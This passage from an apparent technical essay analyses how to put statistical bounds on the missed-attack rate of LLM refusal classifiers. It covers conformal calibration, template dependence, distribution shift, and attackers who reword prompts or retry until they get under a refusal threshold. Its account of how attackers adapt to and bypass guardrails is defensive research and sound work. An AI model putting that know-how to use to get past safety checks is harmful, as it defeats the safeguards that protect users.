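The middle two rows have the same correlation and design effect, but their limits differ by more than a factor of two. The limit in the last row does not depend on $\rho$. Each template produces at least one miss with probability at least the overall missed-attack rate $R$, so 20 independent templates all produce no misses with probability at most $(1-R)^{20}$. This bound equals 5% at $R=13.9\%$. A developer who wants a 1% limit without making assumptions about how prompts from the same template are related needs 299 templates.

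Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic reported that, for four prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. The card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response is unknown. Kaur also argues that a red-teaming campaign in which an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply is a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

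### Leaving out a family instead of a prompt

The leave-one-out comparison behind the stability arguments shows little if 49 other prompts from the removed prompt's template remain. Suppose a developer writes a guardrail prompt that quotes the opening words of all 20 templates and tells the judge to refuse anything that begins with them. Removing one prompt wouldn't change the guardrail, because the others from its template begin with the same words. The leave-one-out missed-attack rate is therefore 0%, so this blocklist of templates passes the test that the stability section's blocklist of exact prompts failed, even though a new template may get through every time.

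The remedy is to leave out an entire attack family, meaning all prompts that share a template, technique or source dataset. A developer who has no prompts from a template cannot quote its opening words, and all 50 of its prompts may get through. A plain threshold cannot memorise templates, but its position can still depend on one family. If one template produced the five lowest scores, removing the lowest-scoring prompt moves a lowest-score threshold only to the second-lowest score, which comes from the same template. Removing all of the template's prompts moves the threshold to the lowest score from another family.

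Leaving out one prompt estimates performance on a new request in a known template. Leaving out a family estimates performance on a new template from the same source as the first 20. Angelopoulos's theorem covers the second claim if each family counts as one data point and the families, rather than the prompts, are exchangeable. Let $L_k(\tau)$ be the share of family $k$'s prompts that the system misses. For $K$ families, conformal risk control picks the highest threshold that satisfies

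$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k(\tau)+1}{K+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 20 families and a target of 5%, the shares may add up to at most 0.05. Each missed prompt adds 0.02, so the developer can allow two misses among the 1,000 prompts. The ordinary rule, which treats each prompt as a data point, allows 49. A target of 1% requires at least 99 families.

The result also depends on how the developer groups prompts into families. If two templates that use the same trick in different words are treated as separate families, leaving out one still leaves the other in the calibration set. Whatever the grouping, a technique invented after the developer collected the prompts is not a random draw from the same source as the others.

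### Stability bounds for dependent prompts

Some stability bounds allow dependence directly. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, study data that arrive in a sequence, such as prices over time. They assume that the sequence is stationary, meaning that all stretches of equal length have the same joint distribution, and that dependence fades with distance. The coefficient $\varphi(k)$ is the most that knowing the sequence up to some point can change the probability of any event at least $k$ steps later. A sequence is $\varphi$-mixing if $\varphi(k)$ tends to zero. $\beta$-mixing is a weaker condition that averages over the past instead of taking the worst case.

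The i.i.d. proof exchanged a calibration prompt with a new one. In a dependent sequence this exchange changes the expectation, because the neighbours of the old prompt carry information about it. Mohri and Rostamizadeh therefore discard up to $b$ neighbours on each side before the exchange. If the procedure is stable, each discarded prompt changes the loss by at most $\gamma$, and the dependence left across the gap costs at most $\varphi(b)$ each time. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the true and the measured rate is at most

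$$(6b+1)\gamma+3\varphi(b).$$

A wider gap increases the first term and reduces the second. For a high-probability bound that shrinks as $n$ grows, $\gamma$ and $\varphi(b)$ must both fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Even then, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=1/n$ and $\varphi(k)=1/k^2$, 1,000 prompts give an expected gap of at most 9.1 points, but the high-probability margin is far above 100 points. That margin shrinks only like $n^{-1/6}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many prompts.

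Red-team sets rarely meet the conditions of stationarity and fading dependence, and they have no natural order in which dependence fades. Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates. If the developer sorts them by template, consecutive prompts are strongly dependent within a template but independent where one template ends and the next begins, so the sequence is not stationary. If the developer instead takes one prompt from each template in turn, a prompt from the same template appears every 20 steps and the dependence never fades. When a set grows over several campaigns, its distribution also changes whenever red-teamers discover a technique. Mohri and Rostamizadeh knew of no work on sequences that were both dependent and changing in distribution.

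A dependency graph suits prompts built from templates better. In *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) connect data points that may depend on each other and assume that unconnected groups are independent. Their bound does not require the data points to be ordered or their correlation to be known. It replaces the sample size in the fluctuation term with the forest complexity $\Lambda$, which measures how closely the graph resembles a set of trees. For $n$ independent prompts, $\Lambda=n$. For 1,000 prompts in 20 separate groups of 50, $\Lambda$ is at most $20\times50^2=50{,}000$.

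For a configuration fixed in advance, the 95% margin is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\ln(1/0.05)}{2}},$$

or 27.4 points for the 20 groups and 3.9 points for 1,000 independent prompts. The larger margin is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for 20 independent draws, since the graph allows siblings to be copies of each other. Tuning makes it worse. If removing a prompt changes the loss by at most $1/n$, the fluctuation term is five times as large, which already puts it above 100 points, and the expected gap can add another 10. A plain refusal threshold, with $\gamma=1$, gets nothing useful from either theory.

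### When the mixture changes

Suppose now that the prompts are independent but come in the wrong proportions. In the calibration set, 90% of the harmful prompts belong to family A and 10% to family B. At the chosen threshold, the system misses 2% of A and 32% of B, so the overall missed-attack rate is $0.9\times2\%+0.1\times32\%=5\%$. If attackers use the two families equally often, the rate rises to 17%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the prompts within each family are unchanged. A larger calibration set with the same proportions would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

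A developer who does not know the rate in each family can still limit the damage by bounding the size of the shift. Let $p_f$ and $q_f$ be the shares of family $f$ in calibration and in use, and $r_f$ its missed-attack rate. Write $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for the overall rates under the two mixtures. Every $r_f$ lies between 0 and 1, so

$$R_Q-R_P=\sum_f(q_f-p_f)\,r_f\le\sum_{f:\,q_f>p_f}(q_f-p_f).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the mixtures. Here it is $0.5-0.1=0.4$, so the rate in use is at most $5\%+40\%=45\%$.

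The likelihood ratio $q_f/p_f$ gives another bound. Since $q_fr_f=(q_f/p_f)\,p_fr_f$,

$$R_Q\le\Big(\max_f\frac{q_f}{p_f}\Big)R_P.$$

Family B is five times as common in use as in calibration, so the miss rate in use is at most $5\times5\%=25\%$. It would reach 25% if the system missed half of B and none of A.

The total-variation bound is larger because it also allows for attacks that never occurred in calibration. If an unknown technique that always succeeds replaced attacks that the system used to refuse and that made up 40% of the total, the distance would again be 0.4 and the rate would be exactly 45%, but the likelihood ratio would be infinite and its bound useless. The two bounds differ much more when the calibration rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, the even split of A and B gives a total-variation bound of 40.1% and a likelihood-ratio bound of 0.5%.

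Both inequalities hold at every threshold, so they remain valid after tuning. A developer with a 95% upper limit of 1% on the calibration rate can multiply that limit by five and keep the 95% confidence. But the calibration set alone cannot establish the size of the shift. Kaur gives the example of a harmful region of prompts that is extremely rare in the test distribution but makes up nearly all of the traffic in use. A test that finds no failures then places no limit on the rate in use unless the evaluator assumes some link between the distributions.

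Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real user conversations. Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the user queries. The benchmarks therefore can't be treated as samples of ordinary traffic, but a missed-attack rate depends only on attacks. She notes that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, and that she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

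### A bound with a term nobody can observe

The domain-adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues (2010) replaces total variation with a distance that counts only differences relevant to the rules under consideration. Let $\mathcal H$ be a family of rules, such as all thresholds on one score, and let $\varepsilon_P(h)$ and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ be the shares of prompts that rule $h$ handles wrongly in calibration and in use, counting false refusals as well as missed attacks. Then

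$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\le\varepsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

To find the middle term, take two rules from the family and compare how often they disagree on calibration prompts with how often they disagree in use. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs. The developer can estimate it from unlabelled traffic, because disagreement between two rules does not depend on which one is right. The last term is

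$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_P(h)+\varepsilon_Q(h)\big],$$

the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on both distributions. Calculating it requires labels for the new prompts, and a developer who had those could measure the error directly.

Without this term, the bound can be far too low. Suppose half the calibration prompts are benign and score 0.1, while the other half are harmful and score 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors. In use, attackers and ordinary users both write in an encoding that makes the scores meaningless, so half of each group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9. The overall distribution of scores is unchanged, so the middle term is zero. But every threshold, including 0.5, now gets half of all prompts wrong, so $\lambda$ is 50%, which cannot be detected from the unlabelled scores.

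If the developer counts only missed attacks, a threshold of zero makes no errors on either distribution, so $\lambda$ is zero. The middle term then compares only the scores of harmful prompts. To estimate that term, the developer would have to know which prompts in the traffic are harmful, and the missed ones are the hardest to find.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

If the developer knows how the mixture has changed, weights can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration point a weight $w$ equal to the likelihood ratio between use and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with the same kind of shift as here, two groups that keep their internal distributions while their frequencies change. Translated to missed attacks, the developer picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

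$$\sum_{i:\,s(X_i)<\tau}w(X_i)+w(X_{n+1})\le\alpha\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)+w(X_{n+1})\Big).$$

With 900 prompts from A and 100 from B, an even split in use gives A a weight of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and B a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. At the old threshold the system misses 18 prompts from A and 32 from B. The weighted miss rate is therefore 17%, which matches the average of the two families' rates, 2% and 32%. The developer has to lower the threshold to reach 5%. The next prompt's family is usually unknown, but the developer can safely assume the largest weight, 5. The weighted misses can then total at most 45.25, which allows, for example, nine from A and eight from B.

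The guarantee holds on average under the new mixture. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) derives bounds for the threshold actually chosen, also assuming that the likelihood ratio is known. Large weights on a few prompts make the threshold less precise because those prompts dominate the sum. Tibshirani and colleagues approximate the effective sample size with the standard formula $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which gives 360 for the 1,000 prompts here.

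Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a distribution shift but only 82.2% with one. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time under the shift, with more variation between splits. This result used the exact weights, which were available because the researchers had created the shift themselves.

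A developer would have to estimate the weights from attacks found in the traffic. Refused attacks are the easiest to find, but they are a biased sample. The system refuses 98% of A and 68% of B, so if attacks are split evenly between the two families, B makes up only 41% of the refused attacks. Weights based on that share would give an estimated missed-attack rate of 14.3%, when the actual rate is 17%. The method also assumes that the prompts within each family stay the same, but attackers may well use the easier variants of B more often than the red team did.

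Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, avoid likelihood ratios. They fix weights between 0 and 1 in advance, giving more weight to data that they expect to resemble the next point. Let $Z$ be the full sequence of calibration prompts and the next prompt, and $Z^i$ the same sequence with prompt $i$ and the next prompt swapped. The probability of a miss exceeds the target by at most

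$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. If the prompts are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing and the excess is zero for any fixed weights. For independent prompts, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of prompt $i$ and the next prompt.

Suppose a developer has 900 old red-team prompts whose distribution differs from current attacks by 0.3, and 300 recent ones that differ by 0.02. Equal weights allow an excess of up to 46 points. Giving the old prompts a weight of 0.1 lowers this limit to 17 points, and discarding them lowers it to 4 but leaves only 300 prompts. In practice the developer does not know these distances, so the weights reflect its belief about which prompts are still relevant. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights open, but suggest weights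 that decay steadily with age when data drift gradually.

The distances can also be measured on classifier scores rather than texts, which usually makes them smaller. New wording that leaves the scores unchanged does not increase them. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from prediction sets to other expected losses.

Barber and colleagues note that the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues fully correct for a known shift but lose their guarantee if the shift did not happen, whereas fixed weights only limit the effect of a shift but keep their guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

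### A technique that calibration never saw

Neither kind of weight helps with a technique that is missing from the calibration set. Suppose technique C accounts for 20% of attacks in use but has zero probability in the calibration distribution. The likelihood ratio for C then has a zero denominator. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming absolute continuity, meaning that anything with zero probability in calibration also has zero probability in use. The developer can reweight A and B in any way, but the scores from those techniques describe only the other 80% of attacks. If the next prompt gets an infinite weight anyway, no threshold satisfies the condition, and the only safe choice is to refuse everything.

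A technique that is merely rare causes nearly the same problem. If one calibration prompt in 1,000 uses C, its weight is 200, and the effective sample size is about 25. The next prompt's weight alone is 17% of the total, so no threshold can meet a 5% target. The calibration set needs at least four prompts with C, and even then the system can miss at most three of the other 996 and none of the four.

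Fixed weights avoid division by zero, but every calibration prompt is then at a distance of at least 0.2 from the current attacks. Only giving every prompt a weight of zero can make the bound small, and that again means refusing everything.

### A guarantee for each family

A developer who does not trust any estimate of the mixture can try to meet the target in each family separately. If every $r_f$ is at most $\alpha$, then

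$$R_Q=\sum_f q_f r_f\le\alpha$$

for every mixture of those families. Barber and colleagues mention an older version of this idea, Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the data into groups and assumes exchangeability only inside each group.

Using a separate threshold for each attack family would require the system to recognise the family of an incoming attack. It is simpler for the developer to calibrate a threshold for each family and deploy the strictest one for all of them, which can only lower the missed-attack rates of the other families. In the example, B determines the threshold, so the system refuses benign users more often even if attackers hardly ever use B.

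The number of prompts grows with the number of families. For 20 families and no misses at all, the minimum totals are:

| Guarantee | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee in each family | 380 | 1,980 |
| 95% confidence in each family separately | 1,180 | 5,980 |
| 95% confidence in all 20 families at once | 2,340 | 11,940 |

The last row uses a union bound over the 20 families. The 1,000 prompts include 50 from each family, and if none produces a failure, every family's failure rate is at most 11.3% with 95% confidence.

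The correlation of 0.3 does not increase these numbers, because it measures how much the templates differ from each other and each template is tested separately. The prompts within each template family must still be independent draws from it, which is doubtful if the family contains its own clusters, such as ten paraphrases of each request.

Partial knowledge of the mixture can make the target easier to meet. If the developer assumes that B never exceeds 20% of attacks, the worst overall rate at the old threshold is $0.8\times2\%+0.2\times32\%=8\%$, and tightening the threshold modestly may be enough. Without such a cap, the guarantee must hold even for an attacker who uses only B. Even then, the guarantee covers only random draws from the listed families, and each new family needs its own calibration prompts before it can be included.

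## Attackers who respond to the threshold

The bounds for a changed mixture compare the calibration prompts with one other distribution, which stays the same whatever threshold the developer picks. But attackers who can query the system drop the techniques it refuses and repeat the ones that work, so the harmful prompts they send depend on the threshold.

### A distribution that moves with the threshold

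Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the data they are later used on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, counts adversarial attacks as another case. The central idea is a distribution map $\mathcal D(\cdot)$, which assigns to each model the distribution that follows from deploying it. For a refusal threshold, $\mathcal D(\tau)$ is the distribution of harmful prompts that attackers send when $\tau$ is in place, and the rate that matters is the performative risk

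$$\mathrm{PR}(\tau)=\Pr_{X\sim\mathcal D(\tau)}\big(s(X)<\tau\big).$$

Prompts collected under an old threshold $\tau_0$ come from $\mathcal D(\tau_0)$ instead.

Suppose the attackers behind the first section's ten harmful prompts can reword each prompt to lower its score by up to 0.20. They do so only if it gets the prompt through, and they stop just below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the developer expects two misses and gets three, because the prompt that scored 0.64 now scores 0.49. The developer retunes to 0.49, the loosest threshold that misses two of the new prompts, and the attacker rewords the prompt to score 0.48. With scores in steps of 0.01, it takes six rounds to reach 0.44, where that prompt can no longer get through. Each earlier threshold missed 20% in calibration and 30% in use. A developer who knew that attackers could lower scores by 0.20 could have chosen 0.44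 at once, because the performative risk at $\tau$ equals the old missed-attack rate at $\tau+0.20$. The threshold of 0.44 also refuses a second benign prompt.

Retuning does not always converge. Suppose one configuration refuses 99% of role-play attacks and 50% of encoded ones, while another does the reverse, and attackers always use whichever technique works better. After each round the developer switches to the other configuration, which misses 1% of attacks in calibration and 50% in use. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever.

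They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. This is unrelated to algorithmic stability. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution changes little when the model does. The theorem does not cover a plain refusal threshold, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when an attack is missed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability, with no conditions on how the distribution depends on the model. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The alternating example has no single stable model, so stability there has to involve a random mix of models.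 A developer could choose between the two configurations above at random for each prompt. Either technique would then get through 25.5% of the time, so attackers would gain nothing by switching, and the mix would be stable despite the attacks it misses.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) bounds the missed-attack rate directly. It guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the risk is at most $\alpha$ under the distribution that the chosen threshold produces. It finds such a threshold over several deployments, using samples from past ones to choose the next safe threshold. For refusals, those samples would have to include the attacks that got through, which are the hardest to find.

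All these results treat the attackers' response as a fixed function of the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers discover a new technique while the threshold stays the same.

### Many tries at one request

Attackers can also gain by simply trying again. If each try at a request gets through independently with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries does is

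$$g(r)=1-(1-r)^k.$$

With $r=1\%$ and $k=100$, this is 63%.

That figure assumes that every request has the same rate. Suppose instead that the rate $r(X)$ varies between requests and averages 1%. The function $g$ is concave, because a higher rate adds less and less once a request is already likely to succeed within 100 tries. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average:

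$$\mathbb E\big[g(r(X))\big]\le g\big(\mathbb E[r(X)]\big)=63\%.$$

The average is also at least 1%, since 100 tries can't do worse than one. Both extremes are possible:

| How the 1% is distributed over requests | Requests that succeed at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a rate of 1% | 63% |
| Half have a rate of 2%, the rest 0% | 43% |
| One in ten has a rate of 10%, the rest 0% | 10% |
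| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% |

A calibration set with one try per request can't distinguish between these cases. A developer who wants at most 1% of requests to succeed within 100 tries, however the rates vary, needs a single-try rate of about 0.01%. Certifying that with 95% confidence takes 29,808 independent requests, each tried once, with no successes. The developer could instead try 299 requests 100 times each, which takes about the same number of tries but far fewer requests, and does not require the tries at one request to be independent.

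The formula describes an attacker who repeats a request without learning from refusals. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often, even on requests that would never get through by repetition alone. The 100-try diagnostic of Jawad and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker.

### Counting a request as missed if any attack on it works

A developer can take the attacker's choices out of the sampling problem by calibrating on requests instead of prompts. Let $A(x)$ be the set of prompts that an attacker may use to make request $x$, including every rewording, template and encoding the developer wants to cover. The any-attack loss is

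$$L(\tau;x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a\in A(x) \text{ has } s(a)<\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lowering the threshold never lets new attacks through, so this loss never rises as the system gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) treats adversarial changes to an input the same way, replacing each example's loss with the largest loss over all allowed changes and then calibrating as usual. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the average guarantee for any such loss, so if the requests are exchangeable, conformal risk control keeps the expected any-attack loss on the next request at or below $\alpha$.

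This guarantee would hold even against attackers who know the threshold, because the loss is calculated for their best attack in $A(x)$. In the toy example, where $A(x)$ contains all rewordings that lower the score by up to 0.20, calibrating on this loss directly gives a threshold of 0.44. The guarantee also requires that the requests not depend on the threshold, so it could fail if a stricter system made people give up on some requests and concentrate on others.

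Calibrating separately for each attack family, as in the previous section, gives a weaker guarantee. It covers an attacker who uses one technique for all requests, but not one who chooses a technique for each request. If 20 techniques each work on a different 5% of requests, an attacker who tries all 20 succeeds on every request.

The difficulty is that nobody can compute the any-attack loss. The set $A(x)$ is far too large to search, so a red team tries a finite subset $S(x)$ and records a loss $\hat L(\tau;x)$ of 1 only if some attack in that subset works. Every attack in $S(x)$ is also in $A(x)$, so

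$$\hat L(\tau;x)\le L(\tau;x)$$

for every request and threshold. The measured loss is therefore too low wherever the search missed something. Lower losses can only raise the threshold that conformal risk control picks, so the result is at least as lax as the one that the true losses would have given.

A red team may try 100 rewordings of a request and find none that scores below 0.61. The request then counts as safe at a threshold of 0.50, even if an attacker later finds a rewording that scores 0.35. If the search finds a working attack for a share $q$ of the vulnerable requests, the measured rate of vulnerable requests is on average $q$ times the true rate. With 199 requests and a target of 5%, the developer can allow nine measured misses. At $q=50\%$, the chance that the next request is vulnerable is then about 10%, and adding more requests of the same kind will not reduce that chance.

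Searching longer raises $q$, but the red team can't tell how far $q$ still is from 1. If 0.1% of random rewordings of a request work, a search of 100 tries finds nothing 90% of the time, while an attacker with 10,000 tries almost certainly succeeds. Running a much stronger search on part of the calibration set can reveal only part of this gap.

The remaining guarantee covers the next request only if the attacker uses the same search procedure and budget as the red team used. A guarantee against all allowed attacks would need an upper bound on the any-attack loss, and red-teaming alone provides only lower bounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that stronger, adaptive attacks can bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

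### Stability when the model trains against an attack

A developer might respond to successful attacks by training the classifier on them. In adversarial training, each update of the model uses an attacked version of a training example. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) bounds the expected gap between the loss on attacked new examples and the loss on attacked training examples. It studies image classification with an attacker who may change each pixel by at most a small amount.

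The bound depends on expansiveness, Tian and Mao's term for how far the attacked image moves relative to the size of a change in the model's parameters. Replacing one of $n$ training images shifts the trained parameters slightly. If expansiveness is bounded, the attack on any given image also shifts only slightly, and the expected gap shrinks like $1/n$.

The constant in front of $1/n$ can be very large. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, the bound contains a sum over training steps whose terms at least double with each step, so the sum exceeds two billion after 30 steps. For strongly convex losses and a training attack with low expansiveness, the bound does not depend on the number of steps.

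The standard attack, sign-PGD (projected gradient descent), does not satisfy the condition. At each step, it calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then moves the pixel a fixed distance in that direction. A tiny change in the model can flip the direction, so expansiveness is unbounded. Tian and Mao's bound then levels off at a constant as $n$ grows. They point out that this does not prove the gap itself persists, because they derived only an upper bound.

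Their experiments suggest that the sign function does matter. When they replaced it with a smooth function on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the gap between training and test error narrowed. But models trained against the smoother attack remained vulnerable to sign-PGD, even on the training images. Generalisation improved partly because the smoother attack was weaker.

Rewriting a prompt is rarely a small change in Tian and Mao's sense. If a search returns the best of several jailbreak templates, a slight change in the classifier may make it return a different one, much as the sign function flips a pixel. The bound also applies only to one particular attack, so one could not tell from a small gap how many requests a better attack could get through.

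### Refusing what the training data leave open

Some guarantees hold however attackers choose their prompts. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtains one by letting a classifier see a whole batch of inputs before deciding which to reject. For a refusal system, rejecting a prompt would mean refusing it.

The developer first fits a rule $h$ from a family $C$ to $n$ labelled prompts. An adversary who knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm, Rejectron, then replaces any number of prompts in a batch of $n$ new ones. Rejectron receives the batch without labels and searches $C$ for another rule that agrees with $h$ on all the training prompts but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch. If it finds one, it rejects every prompt in the batch on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search on the rest.

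Suppose each candidate classifier is a threshold on a single score. Benign training prompts score up to 0.40, harmful ones score 0.60 or more, and the fitted threshold is 0.50. If attackers flood the batch with harmful prompts that score 0.45, the fitted threshold classifies them all as benign, while a threshold of 0.42, which fits the training data equally well, classifies them all as harmful. Rejectron rejects these prompts because the two classifications differ, and it doesn't need to determine which threshold is right.

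The proof assumes that some rule $f$ in the family is correct on every prompt. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch after Rejectron stopped, then $f$ itself would agree with $h$ on the training data and disagree with it on that share, so the search would have continued. Rejectron also never rejects a training prompt, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that it therefore seldom rejects new prompts from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors in the batch and the share of the original, unmodified prompts that it would reject are both at most

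$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family.

A single threshold has $d=1$, and 10,000 prompts then give a limit of 5.4% at 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 390,000 labelled prompts and a batch of the same size. With $d=100$ and 10,000 prompts, the limit is 53.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, achieve a limit of smaller order than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

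The limit also applies to the whole batch, not just the attacks in it. If a batch of 10,000 contains 100 attacks, a 5.4% limit allows up to 539 errors, so the system may miss every attack. The result is more useful against mass campaigns. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker who has found one error can repeat it, which defeats any method that decides what to reject without looking at the new inputs. Rejectron detects such repetition once it makes up a large enough share of the batch.

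Waiting for a batch is impractical in a chat service, where people expect immediate answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method afterwards, for example once a day, to flag content for inspection. The method also sets no fixed limit on the share of prompts rejected in use. That share can exceed the rejection rate on clean prompts by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so if ordinary users change their habits, the system may refuse most of their prompts.

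The assumption of a perfect rule is also doubtful, as the judo and sniping questions showed for the Jev filter. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider families whose best rule has an error rate of $\eta$, and show that the combined rate of errors and rejections can't in general be reduced below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. With $\eta=1\%$, that is 10%, up to a constant factor.

### Counting mistakes instead of rates

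Online learning theory also assumes no distribution over prompts. Prompts arrive one at a time in an order that an adversary may choose, and the system receives feedback after each decision on whether it was right. A mistake bound limits the number of errors over the whole sequence.

Suppose the developer considers 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and one of them is correct on every prompt. The system keeps every threshold that has been right so far and follows their majority vote. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds, leaving at most 50, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. An attacker can therefore cause at most six mistakes, counting both missed attacks and false refusals.

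This guarantee requires a reliable label after every prompt, a threshold that classifies every prompt correctly, and a finite grid of possible thresholds. If the threshold can be any value between 0 and 1, an adversary can keep choosing scores between thresholds that fit the labels so far and cause mistakes forever. The smallest mistake bound that any algorithm can achieve for a family of classifiers is called the family's Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on a continuous score have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though their VC dimension is only 1.

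Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this theory to a language model's output. They treat each safe response as a rule that determines which tokens belong in it, and count the tokens on which the model departs from the safest response it could give. The best possible bound on these mistakes is the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. They use a result by Manurangsi and Rubinstein, who showed, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor for every class.

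Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make on a restricted request. They argue that this also protects the model, because attackers face the same difficulty and can't break its safety training in a predictable way.

The hardness result is about the worst case. Particular families can be easy, such as the 101 thresholds, whose dimension is six. The argument about attackers is weaker still, because an attacker can find a jailbreak without knowing a mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite work on automated searches for jailbreaks that transfer between models. Their demonstration consists of a few prompts to commercial models about the hardness result, with a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the "safe" answer. A count of wrong tokens within a response does not give a missed-attack rate, so the theory does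 not help to set a refusal threshold.

### Verifying a region instead of testing prompts

Formal verification could in principle provide the upper limit that red-teaming can't, by proving that a classifier refuses every input in some region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* on three guardrail classifiers they had built from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

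Each classifier turns a prompt into a vector $v$ and calculates the score $\sigma(w\cdot v+b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed weights and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues took the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, aligned with the directions in which the vectors vary most. The score is lowest at the corner of the box where each coordinate is at the lower end of its range if its weight is positive and at the upper end if its weight is negative. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier refuses every vector in the box.

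Kezins and colleagues tested one large box and several smaller ones for each classifier, at two thresholds. Every box contained a vector that scored too low, so none passed.

A box can fail even when every prompt used to build it scores high enough. Suppose four harmful prompts have the vectors (4, 1), (0, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0), and the score is $\sigma(0.5v_1+v_2-0.5)$. All four score at least 0.62. The smallest box around them has a corner at (0, 0), which scores 0.38, although there may be no prompt with that vector.

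Kezins and colleagues reply that some real prompts failed too. The lowest scores among the 10,000 texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, well below all the thresholds. But this makes the result for the large boxes unsurprising, because a box that contains a failing prompt can't pass. Checking the scores of the 10,000 texts would have shown that the large boxes fail, without any geometry.

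The failures also fit the theory of random sampling. Kezins and colleagues used the lowest-score rule from the first section, setting their "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts. If the prompts are exchangeable, this rule misses one new prompt in 101 on average, or roughly 100 in 10,000.

They also calculated probabilities by fitting a mixture of Gaussian (normal) distributions to the harmful vectors. Because the score depends on a weighted sum of coordinates, the share of the fitted distribution above a threshold has an exact formula. Kezins and colleagues call this share the coverage. The table sets it beside the results on 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts:

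| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (optimal) | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| BERT | 0.48 (optimal) | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 100% | 3% | 80% |

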